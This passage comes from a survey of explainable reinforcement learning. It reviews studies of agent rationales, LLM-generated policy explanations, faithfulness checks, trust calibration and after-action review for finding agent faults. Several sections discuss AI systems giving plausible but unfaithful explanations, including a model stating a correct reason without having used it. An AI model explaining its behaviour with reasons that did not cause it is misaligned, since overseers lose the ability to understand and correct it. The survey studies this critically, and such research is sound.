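| Human-likeness | Whether it looked as if a human had written it |
| Adequate justification | Whether it justified the move |
| Understandability | Whether it helped them understand why the agent acted as it did |

Rationales from both versions of the network scored significantly higher than the random rationales on all four measures (p < 0.001), but lower than the best human ones.

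All four are impressions, and participants did not have to predict a move, describe the frog's strategy or find a fault. The moves in the videos also came from human players, so there was no agent whose reasons the rationales could match.

The random rationales scored badly partly because some mentioned objects that were not on the screen. People can check a rationale against what they see, but not against the process that produced the move. Human-likeness is an even poorer indicator of accuracy. Some of the network's sentences call the logs "laws", probably because of errors in transcribing the players' speech, and one participant thought that spelling mistakes made a rationale more likely to be human.

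In the second study, 65 people compared the two versions. They preferred the complete version by 48 to 15 for confidence in the agent, by 46 to 17 for a robot that had made a mistake, and by 45 to 18 for one that had done something unexpected. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, explain that the focused version reflects what the agent considers, while the complete version can use information that the agent does not. So in each comparison, more than 70% of those who expressed a preference chose the version less closely tied to what the agent considers.

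Their reasons make this more worrying. One participant expected that knowing the agent's plans would help them catch its mistakes in advance. Another wanted to find the faulty step in the agent's reasoning and fix it. But if the rationale mentions a log that the agent can't see, the faulty step won't be in the rationale.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models made it possible to write rationales without collecting human ones. In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) also tried to give the model some information about how the agent decides:

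1. They train a decision tree to copy the agent, using only its recorded states and actions.
2. For the move in question, they follow the tree from top to bottom and list the conditions it checked, such as whether a certain room contains rubble.
3. They give the language model these conditions, the move and a description of the task, and ask it for an explanation.

They tested this in a simulated search and rescue mission with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues the victims. Some agents dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them. Others explored every room first. In some situations, both kinds of agent would make the same move, so the move alone doesn't reveal the strategy. The researchers checked by hand how often the explanations named the right strategy in these situations, with 20 explanations for each figure:

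| What the language model knew about the agent | Agent that clears and rescues at once | Agent that explores first |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions from the decision tree | 90% | 90% |
| Examples of its states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Nothing | 70% | 0% |

Without the tree, GPT-4 predicted that the agent would do what seems sensible in a rescue, and it was wrong every time the agent did something else. Current models may make better use of the examples, but no model can work out the strategy from a single ambiguous move alone.

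The tree also reduced the number of false statements. Depending on the situation, these appeared in 0% to 15% of the explanations based on the tree, and in 12% to 60% of those written with no information about the agent.

Forty people then made 1,106 choices between pairs of explanations. They preferred explanations based on the tree to those based on examples and to a plain list of the tree's conditions. They did not prefer explanations written by a human expert. About half of the explanations based on examples contained a false fact or faulty reasoning, but these errors made no significant difference to people's choices, even though they could see what the agent did next.

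A follow-up study, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), tested prediction as well as preference. In it, 29 people predicted an agent's next action, first without an explanation and then with one. They predicted significantly better with the tree-based explanations than with example-based explanations, the list of conditions, or no explanation. The size of the gain over no explanation is unclear, because the paper gives the odds ratio as 4.0 in the main text and 14.2 in the appendix.

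People preferred the human expert's explanations this time (p < 0.001), but did not predict significantly better with them. Only 16 cases had a correct prediction with one kind of explanation and a wrong prediction with the other. The p-value of 0.455 implies that these cases split ten to six, and 16 cases are too few to show that both kinds help people predict equally well.

People predicted the agent's behavior much better with the tree-based explanations than with the example-based ones, but did not significantly prefer them (p = 0.28). In interviews, some participants said they knew that an example-based explanation did not fit the agent's strategy, but liked it as much or more because it could have been true of another agent.

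Zhang and colleagues also conclude that people can't reliably detect false statements. Participants were not significantly more likely to mark false statements as false than true ones (odds ratio 1.62, p = 0.61). However, the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 10, so the study can't rule out that people notice many false statements.

The researchers knew the agents' real strategies because the agents in these studies followed hand-written rules. An agent that has learned its policy may be harder to copy. The trees chose the same action as the agent 83% to 100% of the time in search and rescue, but only 78% in Pacman. The system gives no explanation when the tree and the agent disagree about the current move, which removes the obvious errors. But a tree can pick the same move for a different reason, and the explanation would then describe the tree's reason instead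 of the agent's.

### Checking an explanation against the agent

Researchers have since proposed several checks that don't depend on users' opinions. The simplest compares explanations with what the agent did. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* turns each explanation into a rule of the form "in this condition, take this action" and counts how often the rules choose the same action as the agent. On average, the rules matched the agent 75% of the time in MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, and 41% in Lunar Lander. After tuning, the match in MountainCar rose to 94%. The researchers wrote the explanations with a fixed template because the language models they tried left out some of the information in the data.

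*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) uses human and language-model judges to score whether an account of an agent's behavior matches the log of what it did. This can expose invented events, but it may miss an invented reason, because a wrong reason can still fit every recorded action. For example, if cars always come from the left when the frog is left of center, then "it goes right when a car is coming" and "it goes right when it is left of center" fit the log equally well.

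Some newer agents write out their reasoning before they act, so the reasoning could influence what they do. For robots that work this way, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioral faithfulness, which researchers can judge from the written reasoning and the actions, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires that the reasoning cause the action. To verify mechanistic faithfulness, researchers have to change a step in the reasoning and see whether the action changes.

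*Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that decides whether to intervene or abstain. After training with RL, the type of intervention named in the model's reasoning matched the correct one 47% of the time, up from 38%. The paper warns that this improvement isn't evidence of faithfulness, because a model can state the correct reason without having used it. Reading the model's internal activity after it has written the reason doesn't show whether it used that reason either, since the activity may only reflect the text.

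Admoni measured faithfulness by estimating which parts of the input influenced a language model's decision and which influenced its explanation, then comparing the two. Their agreement was largely unrelated to the model's accuracy at its task, so a model that usually makes good decisions may still explain them unfaithfully.

### A test that separates plausibility from faithfulness

These checks show whether an explanation is accurate, but not how an inaccurate one affects people who believe it. To find that out, researchers need to give people equally convincing true and false rationales and see what they predict.

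Research on language models offers a starting point for testing rationales. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tests whether people who read a model's explanation can correctly predict its answers to other questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) add a round of predictions before the explanation to measure what the explanation contributes. A test of agents' rationales would also need a deliberately false version.

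The frog moves right when it is left of center, with cars to its left and in front of it. Suppose the agent sees only the cells around the frog, and researchers first find out why it moves right by changing the game. When they remove the cars, the frog moves forward instead. When they shift the frog and the cars together to the right side of the board, it still moves right. So it is avoiding the cars, and its distance from the center doesn't matter.

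Three groups of participants see the original move, each with a different rationale:

- **True:** "I moved right to get away from the cars on my left and ahead."
- **False:** "I moved right to get closer to the center and have more room there."
- **Empty:** "I moved right because that was the best move for me to make."

The true, false and empty rationales are all about the same length and in the same style, and all fit what people can see. A separate group should rate the true and false rationales beforehand, so that the researchers can reword them until they are equally convincing. The empty rationale can be just as fluent but will probably seem a weaker justification.

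Participants then predict the agent's move in new situations, without being told whether they were right:

| New situation | Choices | Prediction from the true rationale | Prediction from the false rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of center, cars to the left and ahead | Right or stay | Right | Right |
| Left of center, no cars nearby | Forward or right | Forward | Right |
| Right of center, cars to the left and ahead | Right or stay | Right | Stay |

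The first situation should not count in the comparison, because someone who believes the false rationale also answers it correctly. The other two have different correct answers, so nobody can succeed by always choosing "right".

Suppose the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Rationale | Correct in the last two situations | Rated as convincing, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 80% | 4.2 |
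| False | 20% | 4.2 |
| Empty | 50% | 2.8 |

People's predictions were 30 percentage points more accurate with the true rationale than with the empty one, and 30 points less accurate with the false one, although the ratings alone would suggest that the true and false rationales are equally good. If all three groups had scored 50%, it would mean that people ignored the rationales or failed to apply them. The gap between true and false is twice that between true and empty, so detecting it takes only about a quarter as many people. But without the empty rationale, a study couldn't determine whether the true one helps or the false one harms.

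A study that compares true and false explanations has to present both in the same format, because format has effects of its own. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) showed 231 people explanations of a self-driving car as text, program code or a decision tree, all derived from the same policy. People rated the text as more usable than the tree but predicted the car's actions better with the tree. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), people preferred language to both trees and maps of important features, and did better with language than with the maps. But they made more mistakes in a row with language than with trees (p = 0.001). If the true explanation were a tree and the false one a sentence, researchers couldn't separate the effect of accuracy from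 the effect of format.

The new situations also have to depend on the reason given. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 predict agents' actions from its own explanations. For agents that cleared rubble at once and were about to reach their current goal, the tree-based explanations always named that goal correctly, but only 40% of GPT-4's next-action predictions were correct, compared with 65% when it had no information about the agent. The agent was just completing the goal named in the explanation, so knowing that goal was little help in predicting the next action. Conversely, for agents that followed a fixed route, GPT-4 correctly predicted 65% of next actions from examples without ever identifying the reason for them.

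One move is only an illustration, and a real study would need many moves and several kinds of false reason, because a rationale about the center might fail for being odd rather than false. The closest study so far is the 2025 comparison of tree-based and example-based explanations, which came from the same language model and differed in accuracy. But the false explanations were false by accident, and the situations participants saw were not limited to those where the true and false explanations disagreed.

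### Whether unfaithful rationales are acceptable

Ehsan and colleagues defend rationales as a form of communication. People often don't know the real causes of their own behavior and come up with plausible reasons when asked. Listeners accept these reasons and learn from them. Rationales also require no technical knowledge and are quick enough to use while a person and an agent work together. Where people need a more accurate account, Ehsan and colleagues suggest adding other explanations. They chose the word "rationale" partly because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses.

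Zhang and colleagues argue, more practically, that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, and that how faithful that is depends on its purpose and audience. For example, people use theories that are surely wrong in detail to predict what their pets will do, and they plan around those predictions well enough.

The comparison with people is imperfect, though, because an RL agent may have learned to play in a way that no person would. A plausible reason for a person's action is often roughly right because the speaker and the listener have similar minds, but a rationale drawn from human players will replace such an agent's strange reason with a normal one. In the search and rescue results, for example, explanations produced without the tree were mostly right about agents that behaved as expected and always wrong about those that did not. Someone who oversees an agent needs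 explanations most when it behaves unexpectedly.

Users are unlikely to correct the error because they tend to make it themselves, so a rationale that repeats it confirms what they already believe. In the 2023 study, ten people who could question the language model about an agent also often assumed that the agent would clear rubble and rescue victims at once.

Explanations can deceive people even when nobody intends them to. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a study in which a robot that explained itself only in unlabeled numbers unexpectedly gained the trust of people with and without a background in AI. Some of those without a background thought the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't understand it.

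A plausible reason may be all that anyone wants from a game companion. But defending rationales as useful to an overseer requires evidence that people predict the agent correctly when it behaves unusually, and most rationales lack it. There is some such evidence for tree-based explanations but none for the Frogger rationales. Developers could label a rationale as how a person might have explained the move, but the label may not help much, because some of Zhang and colleagues' participants preferred an explanation even though they knew it did not fit the agent.

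## Whether explanations calibrate trust or only raise it

Fluent explanations can lead people to rely on an agent that often fails, yet researchers frequently count a rise in trust as a success. Singh and colleagues listed higher trust among the expected benefits of their explanations, although their agents failed or took an inefficient route in every scenario. A better aim is calibrated trust, which matches the agent's competence in each situation. Few studies of RL agents have tested for it, because that requires at least two agents of different quality, or one agent with known strengths and weaknesses.

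### Trust that matches what the agent can do

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It gives examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered. An explanation that raised trust would have helped the mill operators but worsened the crew's overreliance on the navigation system.

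Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between trust and capability. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. They also describe resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. Someone who rates every agent 4 out of 5 has poor resolution, even if 4 is right for the average agent. Trust can also be more or less specific. A viewer with highly specific trust might rely on a Pacman agent to clear empty corridors but not to hunt ghosts.

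### The same increase for a good agent and a bad one

Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, argues that researchers can't interpret a rise in trust unless they know how trustworthy the agent is. A good explanation of a poor agent, for example, should lower trust in it.

Suppose two Pacman agents look equally skilled most of the time. When a ghost gets close, the good agent escapes nine times in ten and the bad one only half the time. Participants rate their trust in each agent from 1 to 5. Some see no explanation, some read a fluent rationale for each move, and some watch a fair sample of close encounters with ghosts. These results are invented:

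| Explanation | Good agent | Bad agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Rationales | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Clips of close encounters | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The rationales raise trust in both agents by 0.8 points. This inflates trust, because people think better of an agent that dies in half of its close encounters and still barely distinguish it from the good one. The clips calibrate trust, raising it by 0.8 points for the good agent and lowering it by 0.8 points for the bad one.

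Researchers who tested only the good agent could not tell these explanations apart, because both raise its rating by the same amount. Averaging over the two agents would be worse. The rationales would show a gain of 0.8 and the clips no gain, so the researchers would recommend the explanation that misleads people. They need to subtract the change in the bad agent's rating from the change in the good agent's, which gives 0 for the rationales and 1.6 for the clips.

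Comparing two changes usually takes about four times as many people as testing a single change of the same size. Here the clips move the ratings in opposite directions, which doubles the effect, so the comparison needs only about as many people as testing a single change.

A wide gap in trust ratings shows good resolution but not necessarily good calibration, because there is no known correct rating for an agent that escapes half the time. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people for survival estimates, as with policy summaries. The correct estimates here are about 90 and 50 escapes in the next 100 close encounters. People who answered 98 and 75 would be distinguishing the agents but overtrusting both, especially the worse one.

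### Ratings, choices, reliance and overrides

Miller separates perceived trust, which people report, from demonstrated trust, which they show by relying on the agent. To measure demonstrated trust, researchers need a task with a measurable result and participants who are free not to rely on the agent and know they could lose something by relying on it wrongly. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that researchers often confuse the attitude with the behavior, which may be one reason studies disagree about whether transparency increases trust.

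| Measure | What participants do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Say how much they trust the agent | They might not act on it |
| Choice of agent | Pick which of two agents will act for them | People who trust neither must still pick one |
| Reliance | Hand a task to the agent or do it themselves | Depends on their own skill and the effort involved |
| Override | Take control or let the agent continue | Cautious people take over too often if it costs them nothing |

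Ratings can reflect things other than trust in the agent. For example, the more useful summaries in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* did not earn higher ratings, including for trustworthiness. The paper suggests this may be because participants were used to the flowchart style of the simpler summaries.

To measure choice, Miller recommends letting participants learn about two agents and then choose one for each of several tasks, without seeing what either would do. Miller's example is Huber and colleagues' comparison of Pacman agents. This method suits someone who has to buy one of two products, but it can't detect inflated trust. The rationales in the example above raise both ratings equally, so they wouldn't change people's choices.

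Miller's other design gives each participant one agent and lets them choose between using it and doing the task themselves. The right choice depends on the person as well as the agent, since a skilled player should not hand over to a mediocre agent. Researchers who measure reliance therefore also need to know how well participants do on their own. Lee and See add that people sometimes trust a system but don't use it, because they lack the time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

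Scores for reliance can also mislead. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of assistants based on language models, measures calibrated trust by how often users trust correct results and distrust wrong ones. Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 results right. A user who trusts everything scores 90%. A careful user who catches eight of the ten errors but also rejects 18 correct results scores 80%. If errors do serious harm, the careful user is the better supervisor, so researchers should report trusted errors and rejected correct results separately.

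In their Pong study, Huang and colleagues asked participants to say yes or no to taking control from the agent. Almost half of those who had seen the agent act correctly in a similar critical situation still said yes. The researchers report no penalty for taking over unnecessarily, so choosing to override the agent may show ordinary caution rather than distrust.

### Studies that varied the agent's competence

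Huang and colleagues' driving study is the closest to the design in the worked example, because each participant judged both the better policy and the worse one. People were significantly more willing to take over from the worse policy than from the better one only after seeing the critical states. A test of whether the gap between policies depended on what people had seen gave p = 0.005 for takeovers and p = 0.1 for trust ratings.

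This does not establish that behavior is a more sensitive measure than ratings. The analysis used seven answers per policy from each person for takeovers but one for trust. Participants also only rated how likely they would be to take control, which Lee and See would class as an intention rather than a behavior.

It is also unclear how much people's trust in the two policies should have differed. The worse policy differed mainly by failing in a few simple situations, two of which were in the test. A driver with well-calibrated trust would take over in those two situations and rarely in the others. Huang and colleagues' test combined all seven critical situations, so the result could come from a general wariness of the worse policy.

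Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, also varied the agents' competence. Their 26 participants commanded a fleet in a naval battle game, with one RL agent advising on defense and another on offense. The advisers were fully trained in some games and poorly trained in others. Half of the participants also saw a confidence score with each recommendation. Participants rated their trust after every game, so the study could have tested whether these scores help people distrust a poor adviser. But the published analysis covers how participants changed their strategy after good and bad results, not their trust.

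The trust ratings are hard to interpret because the poorly trained advisers appeared only in the easy games, where scores were higher, so winning might have raised people's trust in them. The confidence score was the log probability the policy assigned to the recommended action, and a poorly trained policy can assign a high probability to a bad action.

The results on strategy suggest why experience alone may not calibrate trust. Players who attacked early and did badly often attacked later in the next game, although the timing of their defense affected the score more. They saw the result only after a whole series of decisions and seem to have changed the wrong part of their plan. People who can't tell which adviser gave them bad advice will likewise find it hard to adjust their trust in each one.

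In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants gave an agent corrective feedback and then decided whether to delegate the task to it. The group shown "salient-contrast" demonstrations of the agent ended up with better agents (average score 9.77) than those shown random demonstrations (9.02) or the control group (8.11), and it delegated most often. Within this group, people who delegated had better agents than people who did not (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no such difference.

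Calibrated trust should produce this pattern, and the evidence comes from a decision rather than a rating. However, the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad agents to participants. Participants who understood the task well may have both trained better agents and judged them more accurately. On average, participants also rated the agent as less capable than themselves, so many had a good reason not to delegate, however well they understood the agent.

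Other studies that used agents of different quality, such as those by Amir and Amir and by Huber and colleagues, measured which agent people chose rather than how much they trusted each one. Madumal and colleagues found that causal chains had no significant effect on trust, but they explained only one agent and could not tell whether it deserved more trust.

### "Trust calibration" tasks that only ask for a rating

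Some recent papers use the word "calibration" for a task that can't measure it. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) fit a decision tree to imitate a trained Ms. Pacman agent and offer the tree as an explanation. In their "trust calibration task", people watch clips of the original agent and the tree playing, then rate their trust in each from 1 to 5.

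In Qian and Zhao's study, thirty people with training in reinforcement learning used the tree to work out the agent's action in four situations, then rated their overall trust in the agent once. The study included no deliberately poor agent and no group without the tree. Qian and Zhao conclude that their method enhances users' trust, but a single rating can't show whether trust increased or whether it was deserved.

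It is also hard to know what the participants based their trust on. The tree's branches test conditions such as whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. A neural network produced these features, and Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the features have no explicit meaning. Someone can follow every branch correctly without learning whether the agent is responding to a ghost or a pill.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) repeats the task with 50 participants and a new method of building the tree. Each person again rated one tree after answering four questions. The questions also seem to come from the earlier paper. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, which fit the earlier tree, but the new tree's worked example tests features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds between 0.81 and 20.08. If participants did see the older tree, their ratings are not evidence about the new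 method.

One of the researchers' Ms. Pacman agents chose the same action at all 173,506 recorded steps, so its tree consisted of a single instruction to always take action 8. That tree is easy to understand and completely faithful, but it should make people trust the agent very little. If one group had rated this tree and another had rated a competent agent's tree, the study could have shown whether the trees help people decide which agent to trust.

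### How well confidence matches accuracy

People can also misjudge their own understanding of an agent. A developer who is wrongly sure that the agent has the intended goal will stop looking for a fault. Towers and colleagues measured this in their goal identification study, published in October 2025, by having the 100 participants rate their confidence in each of their 16 answers. Accuracy varied between the four goals, and guessing would give 25%:

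| Explanation | All goals | Best-identified goal | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | Eating power pills and ghosts: 69.3% | 48% |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | Losing a life: 50.5% | 30% |
| Statement of the next action | 28.7% | Surviving: 46.5% | 23% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | None: the most common answer was wrong for every goal | – |

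The 34.9% for expected rewards comes largely from the agent that was trying to lose a life, which people could identify by its minus signs. The average for the other three goals was about 30%. Anyone who saw no minus sign could rule out losing a life and guess among those three, which would give 33%. So there is no evidence that the expected rewards helped people tell the three goals apart.

Only the videos helped people do better than guessing for every goal, and even they misled people about the agent whose goal was to eat dots. For that agent, 46 answers named power pills and ghosts and 41 named dots. Individual participants got between one and nine of the 16 questions right.

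The next table shows the percentage of correct answers at each level of confidence, with the number of answers in brackets. It combines "unconfident" and "very unconfident" because few people chose the latter.

| Explanation | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from training | 38% (37) | 49% (92) | 56% (213) | 60% (58) |
| Expected rewards | 35% (88) | 33% (132) | 37% (149) | 35% (31) |
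| Next action | 33% (51) | 29% (129) | 30% (172) | 21% (48) |
| Saliency map | 18% (97) | 25% (115) | 24% (143) | 24% (45) |

Participants' confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right only when they saw the videos. With the saliency maps, low confidence was a slight sign that they were wrong, but people who felt confident still did no better than guessing.

The worst case is the explanation that states the next action, where 10 of 48 "very confident" answers (20.8%) were right. Accuracy with this explanation hardly changes between "unconfident" and "confident" and drops only at "very confident", although Towers and colleagues describe it as falling with each step up in confidence. With 48 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 34%, so the result shows that very confident people were usually wrong, but not that they do worse than guessers. People felt confident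 or very confident in 55% of their answers with this explanation, and only 28% of those were correct.

People may have felt sure because a statement like "The agent will move left" is easy to understand, even though it fits several goals. Correct answers with this explanation took longer than incorrect ones (p = 0.029), and Towers and colleagues suggest that participants used the extra time to imagine how the move could serve each goal. The other explanations showed no such difference, so this could be a chance result.

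The study can't measure exactly how overconfident participants were, because its confidence scale doesn't specify how often a "confident" answer should be right. Asking for a percentage would solve this, because answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time.

### Whether earlier studies found the same

Towers and colleagues write that their results agree with two earlier studies, one by Septon and colleagues and one by Huber and colleagues on counterfactual images. They say that participants in all three studies performed poorly despite high confidence, and that participants' self-reports had little or no correlation with their accuracy. The earlier results support only part of this claim.

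Septon and colleagues found that reward bars clearly improved accuracy in both of their environments, so "poor" does not fairly describe everyone's performance. (Towers and colleagues also describe the task as choosing the better of two agents, but participants ranked the priorities of one agent at a time.) Confidence was above the midpoint of the scale, as Towers and colleagues' remark implies. In the driving study, the bars made people more accurate but left their confidence about the same, so they reduced any overconfidence.

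In Septon and colleagues' Pacman study, the least accurate group also gave the lowest ratings. But people who saw only well-chosen clips were less accurate than people who saw bars and gave equally high ratings, so the ratings could not be used to pick out the best condition.

Huber and colleagues' results are clearer evidence that ratings are a poor guide to understanding. People who saw the newer counterfactual images scored about twice as high as the control group on understanding but were less satisfied. Satisfaction is different from confidence, though, so this doesn't show that anyone was overconfident. Both earlier studies also compared groups' average ratings, which can't show whether the participants who felt surest were more often right.

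## After-action review: a procedure for finding an agent's faults

An explanation can show a fault without making people notice it, as the reward bars did with the tank agent's paranoia. The Oregon State University group behind that study later gave people a procedure for examining an agent. People who followed it found nearly three times as many faults as people who had the same explanation but no procedure, though they still missed most of them.

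### From soldiers to agents

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training. A leader collects data on the exercise, restates its objectives and asks the team open questions about what happened. The team agrees on an account, discusses what went wrong and plans what to do differently. Medical teams, transport services and fire crews have since adapted the method. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate overall benefit.

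That evidence doesn't carry over directly to agents, because soldiers review their own performance to improve it. In AAR/AI, one person reviews an agent to decide when to rely on it, and the agent takes no part in the discussion.

### What a better picture leaves undone

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, describe how the group arrived at the idea. Neither saliency maps nor reward bars had proved best in every situation, and the researchers suspected that people struggle to form a coherent picture of an agent that has no model of its world. So they built an agent that predicts the results of its actions and searches through those predictions to choose a move. They also came to think that people were spending much of their effort working out how to examine the agent.

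Viewers can miss a fault even when a better diagram shows it. For example, a diagram might predict two enemy troops of a kind when the enemy can have only one. Both facts are on the screen, but viewers may not think to compare them. A procedure can prompt people to make such comparisons. It can also include having them make a prediction before they see the agent's move, which Dodge and colleagues hoped would make them question the move instead of passively accepting it.

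The evidence for changing the agent is weak. In a study of 22 students, 11 saw the agent's predictions of future states, and 11 saw only its possible moves and their values. Those who saw the predictions made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 in the other group. But according to the full account of the study, both groups watched the same agent, with the predictions hidden from one group. The result therefore shows that people made more of these statements when they were shown more information. Both groups also followed a version of the review, so the study can't show whether the review helped.

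### The steps, with one decision filled in

The agent plays Tug of War, a custom game built in StarCraft II. Two players fight in a top and a bottom lane, and each has a base in both. Every round, they can spend money on buildings that produce troops. Marines are effective against immortals, immortals against banelings, and banelings against marines. The agent looks two rounds ahead. Its explanation is part of its search tree, which shows the moves it considered, the enemy's likely replies, the states it predicts and its estimated chances of winning.

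*Keeping It "Organized and Logical"* (Mai, Khanna et al., 2020) divides the review into seven steps. A facilitator explains the game and the rules of the assessment (step 1), then the agent's objective (step 2). The participant repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision or short run of decisions, then sums up what they learned from all of them (step 7).

Suppose the enemy has many marines in the top lane and has just built its first immortal building in the bottom lane. The answers here are invented, but the fault comes from the group's later experiment:

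| Step | Question | Participant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3. What was supposed to happen | What should the agent do next? | "Buy banelings at the top, because they beat marines." |
| 4. What happened | What did it do? | "It bought marines at the bottom." |
| 5. Why it happened | Why did it do that? | Before seeing the explanation: "Maybe it's protecting the bottom base." After: "It predicts two immortals there next round, and marines beat immortals." |
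| 6. What should change | What would you change, and would you let the agent make this kind of decision for you? | "The enemy can only have one immortal by then. Fix the prediction and spend the money at the top. I wouldn't rely on it when the enemy is building immortals." |

In the first study, participants also noted anything good, bad or interesting on an index card during step 5, so they did not have to rely on memory.

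The participant in the example has found both a failure and a fault. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) defines a failure as a visible decision that the user considers inadequate, here buying marines at the bottom, and a fault as the mistaken reasoning that can lead to one, here predicting an impossible immortal. An agent can also make a good move for a bad reason. If marines at the bottom had been the right purchase anyway, steps 3 and 4 would have raised no suspicion, and only the explanation in step 5 could have exposed the fault.

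### What the first participants said

Mai and colleagues tried the review with 11 students who knew real-time strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. Many said the questions kept their thinking organized. Some found them repetitive, and one found them unnecessary because of previous experience with such games.

Dodge and colleagues saw it as a strength that each question drew a different kind of comment. For example, 71 of the 122 comments on what should happen next were about what could happen, and 56 of the 114 on what to change were about how to do something. But people may have just been answering the question they were asked, and the researchers acknowledge that the wording may explain some of the pattern.

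Several participants also became sure that the agent was following a long-term plan, although it looked only two rounds ahead. Asking "why" may encourage this mistake, because people can feel obliged to give a reason even when the explanation doesn't contain one.

### Finding faults with and without the review

Khanna and colleagues ran the controlled test of the procedure. Their 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience with real-time strategy games and no training in AI. They all watched the same game, knew that the agent would lose, and had to find problems in the same search-tree diagrams. The diagrams contained ten known faults, five at each of two decisions. In one, a damaged base regained health, which the rules don't allow. In another, one move had an over 99% chance of winning and an almost identical move had a 0.1% chance.

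Both groups predicted the agent's move and then described what it did. The review group also explained why the agent made the move and what they would change. They answered the same kinds of questions about every problem they reported, could label each problem, and had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another. The control group marked and described problems in any order.

Each fault was worth two points, one for marking the right place and one for describing what was wrong. Recall is the share of all 20 points that a person earned. Precision is the same credit, counted in whole faults, divided by the number of reports:

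| | With the review (33 people) | Without (32 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 | < 0.0001 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% | < 0.0001 |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% | 0.046 |

On average, people with the review earned credit equal to 2.3 of the ten faults, compared with 0.8 for people without it. Precision also rose, which is encouraging because reporting more problems usually lowers it. Precision was still low, partly because the instructions told people to report anything they considered a problem. A sensible criticism of the agent's strategy earned no credit if it wasn't one of the ten faults, and neither did a second report of the same fault.

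More people found each of the ten faults with the review than without it. Khanna and colleagues write that people with the review were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but this figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference in likelihood. If 10% of people find a fault without the review, an odds ratio of 5.9 means about 40% find it with the review, or about four times as many.

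The faults were also easier to see than most real ones. They came from the agent's own errors, but pilot participants rarely noticed the subtle ones, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten by editing the values in the diagrams. The unedited fault, a single missing marine, was the only one that nobody in the control group found, judging by the paper's numbering.

The experiment tested the extra questions, the labels and the fixed search order together, so it can't show which of them helped. Participants who used labels such as "bad prediction" or "battlefield counting issues" tended to score higher (correlations of 0.46 to 0.54), but they may already have understood the diagrams better. Both groups made predictions, so the study did not test whether predicting first is useful.

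All ten faults broke the rules of the game or contradicted another part of the diagram, so people could find them by checking for consistency. An agent that consistently overvalues immortals might produce no such contradiction. The review is meant to help people decide when to rely on the agent, but the study didn't test whether those who found more faults made better decisions about this.

### What the review costs

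People in the review group spent significantly longer on both decisions (p = 0.025 and p = 0.013), and the extra time may explain part of their advantage. A control group that had to search for equally long would show how much. The groups did not differ significantly in how demanding they found the task, but only 51 people completed that questionnaire, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations.

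Reviewing a whole game this way would take a long time. Mai and colleagues had participants stop at every third decision, and the eight stops took about 50 minutes. At that rate, stopping at all 22 decisions would take more than two hours, plus half an hour for the tutorial. Khanna and colleagues covered only two decisions in a two-hour session, allowing 10 to 40 minutes for each.

They had also chosen those decisions because they contained faults, and cut the search tree down to a part that included the relevant information. Someone assessing a new agent would not know where to look and could spend hours on decisions with nothing wrong. Mai and colleagues suggest letting people pause wherever a decision seems important, though they could then miss faults behind moves that look ordinary. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues propose visual analytics to extend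 the review to agents in more complex environments.

### Redesigning explanations for different ways of solving problems

People also differ in how they approach unfamiliar software. Some gather a lot of information before acting, while others follow the first promising lead. In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) tested a redesign meant for people the original explanations served poorly.

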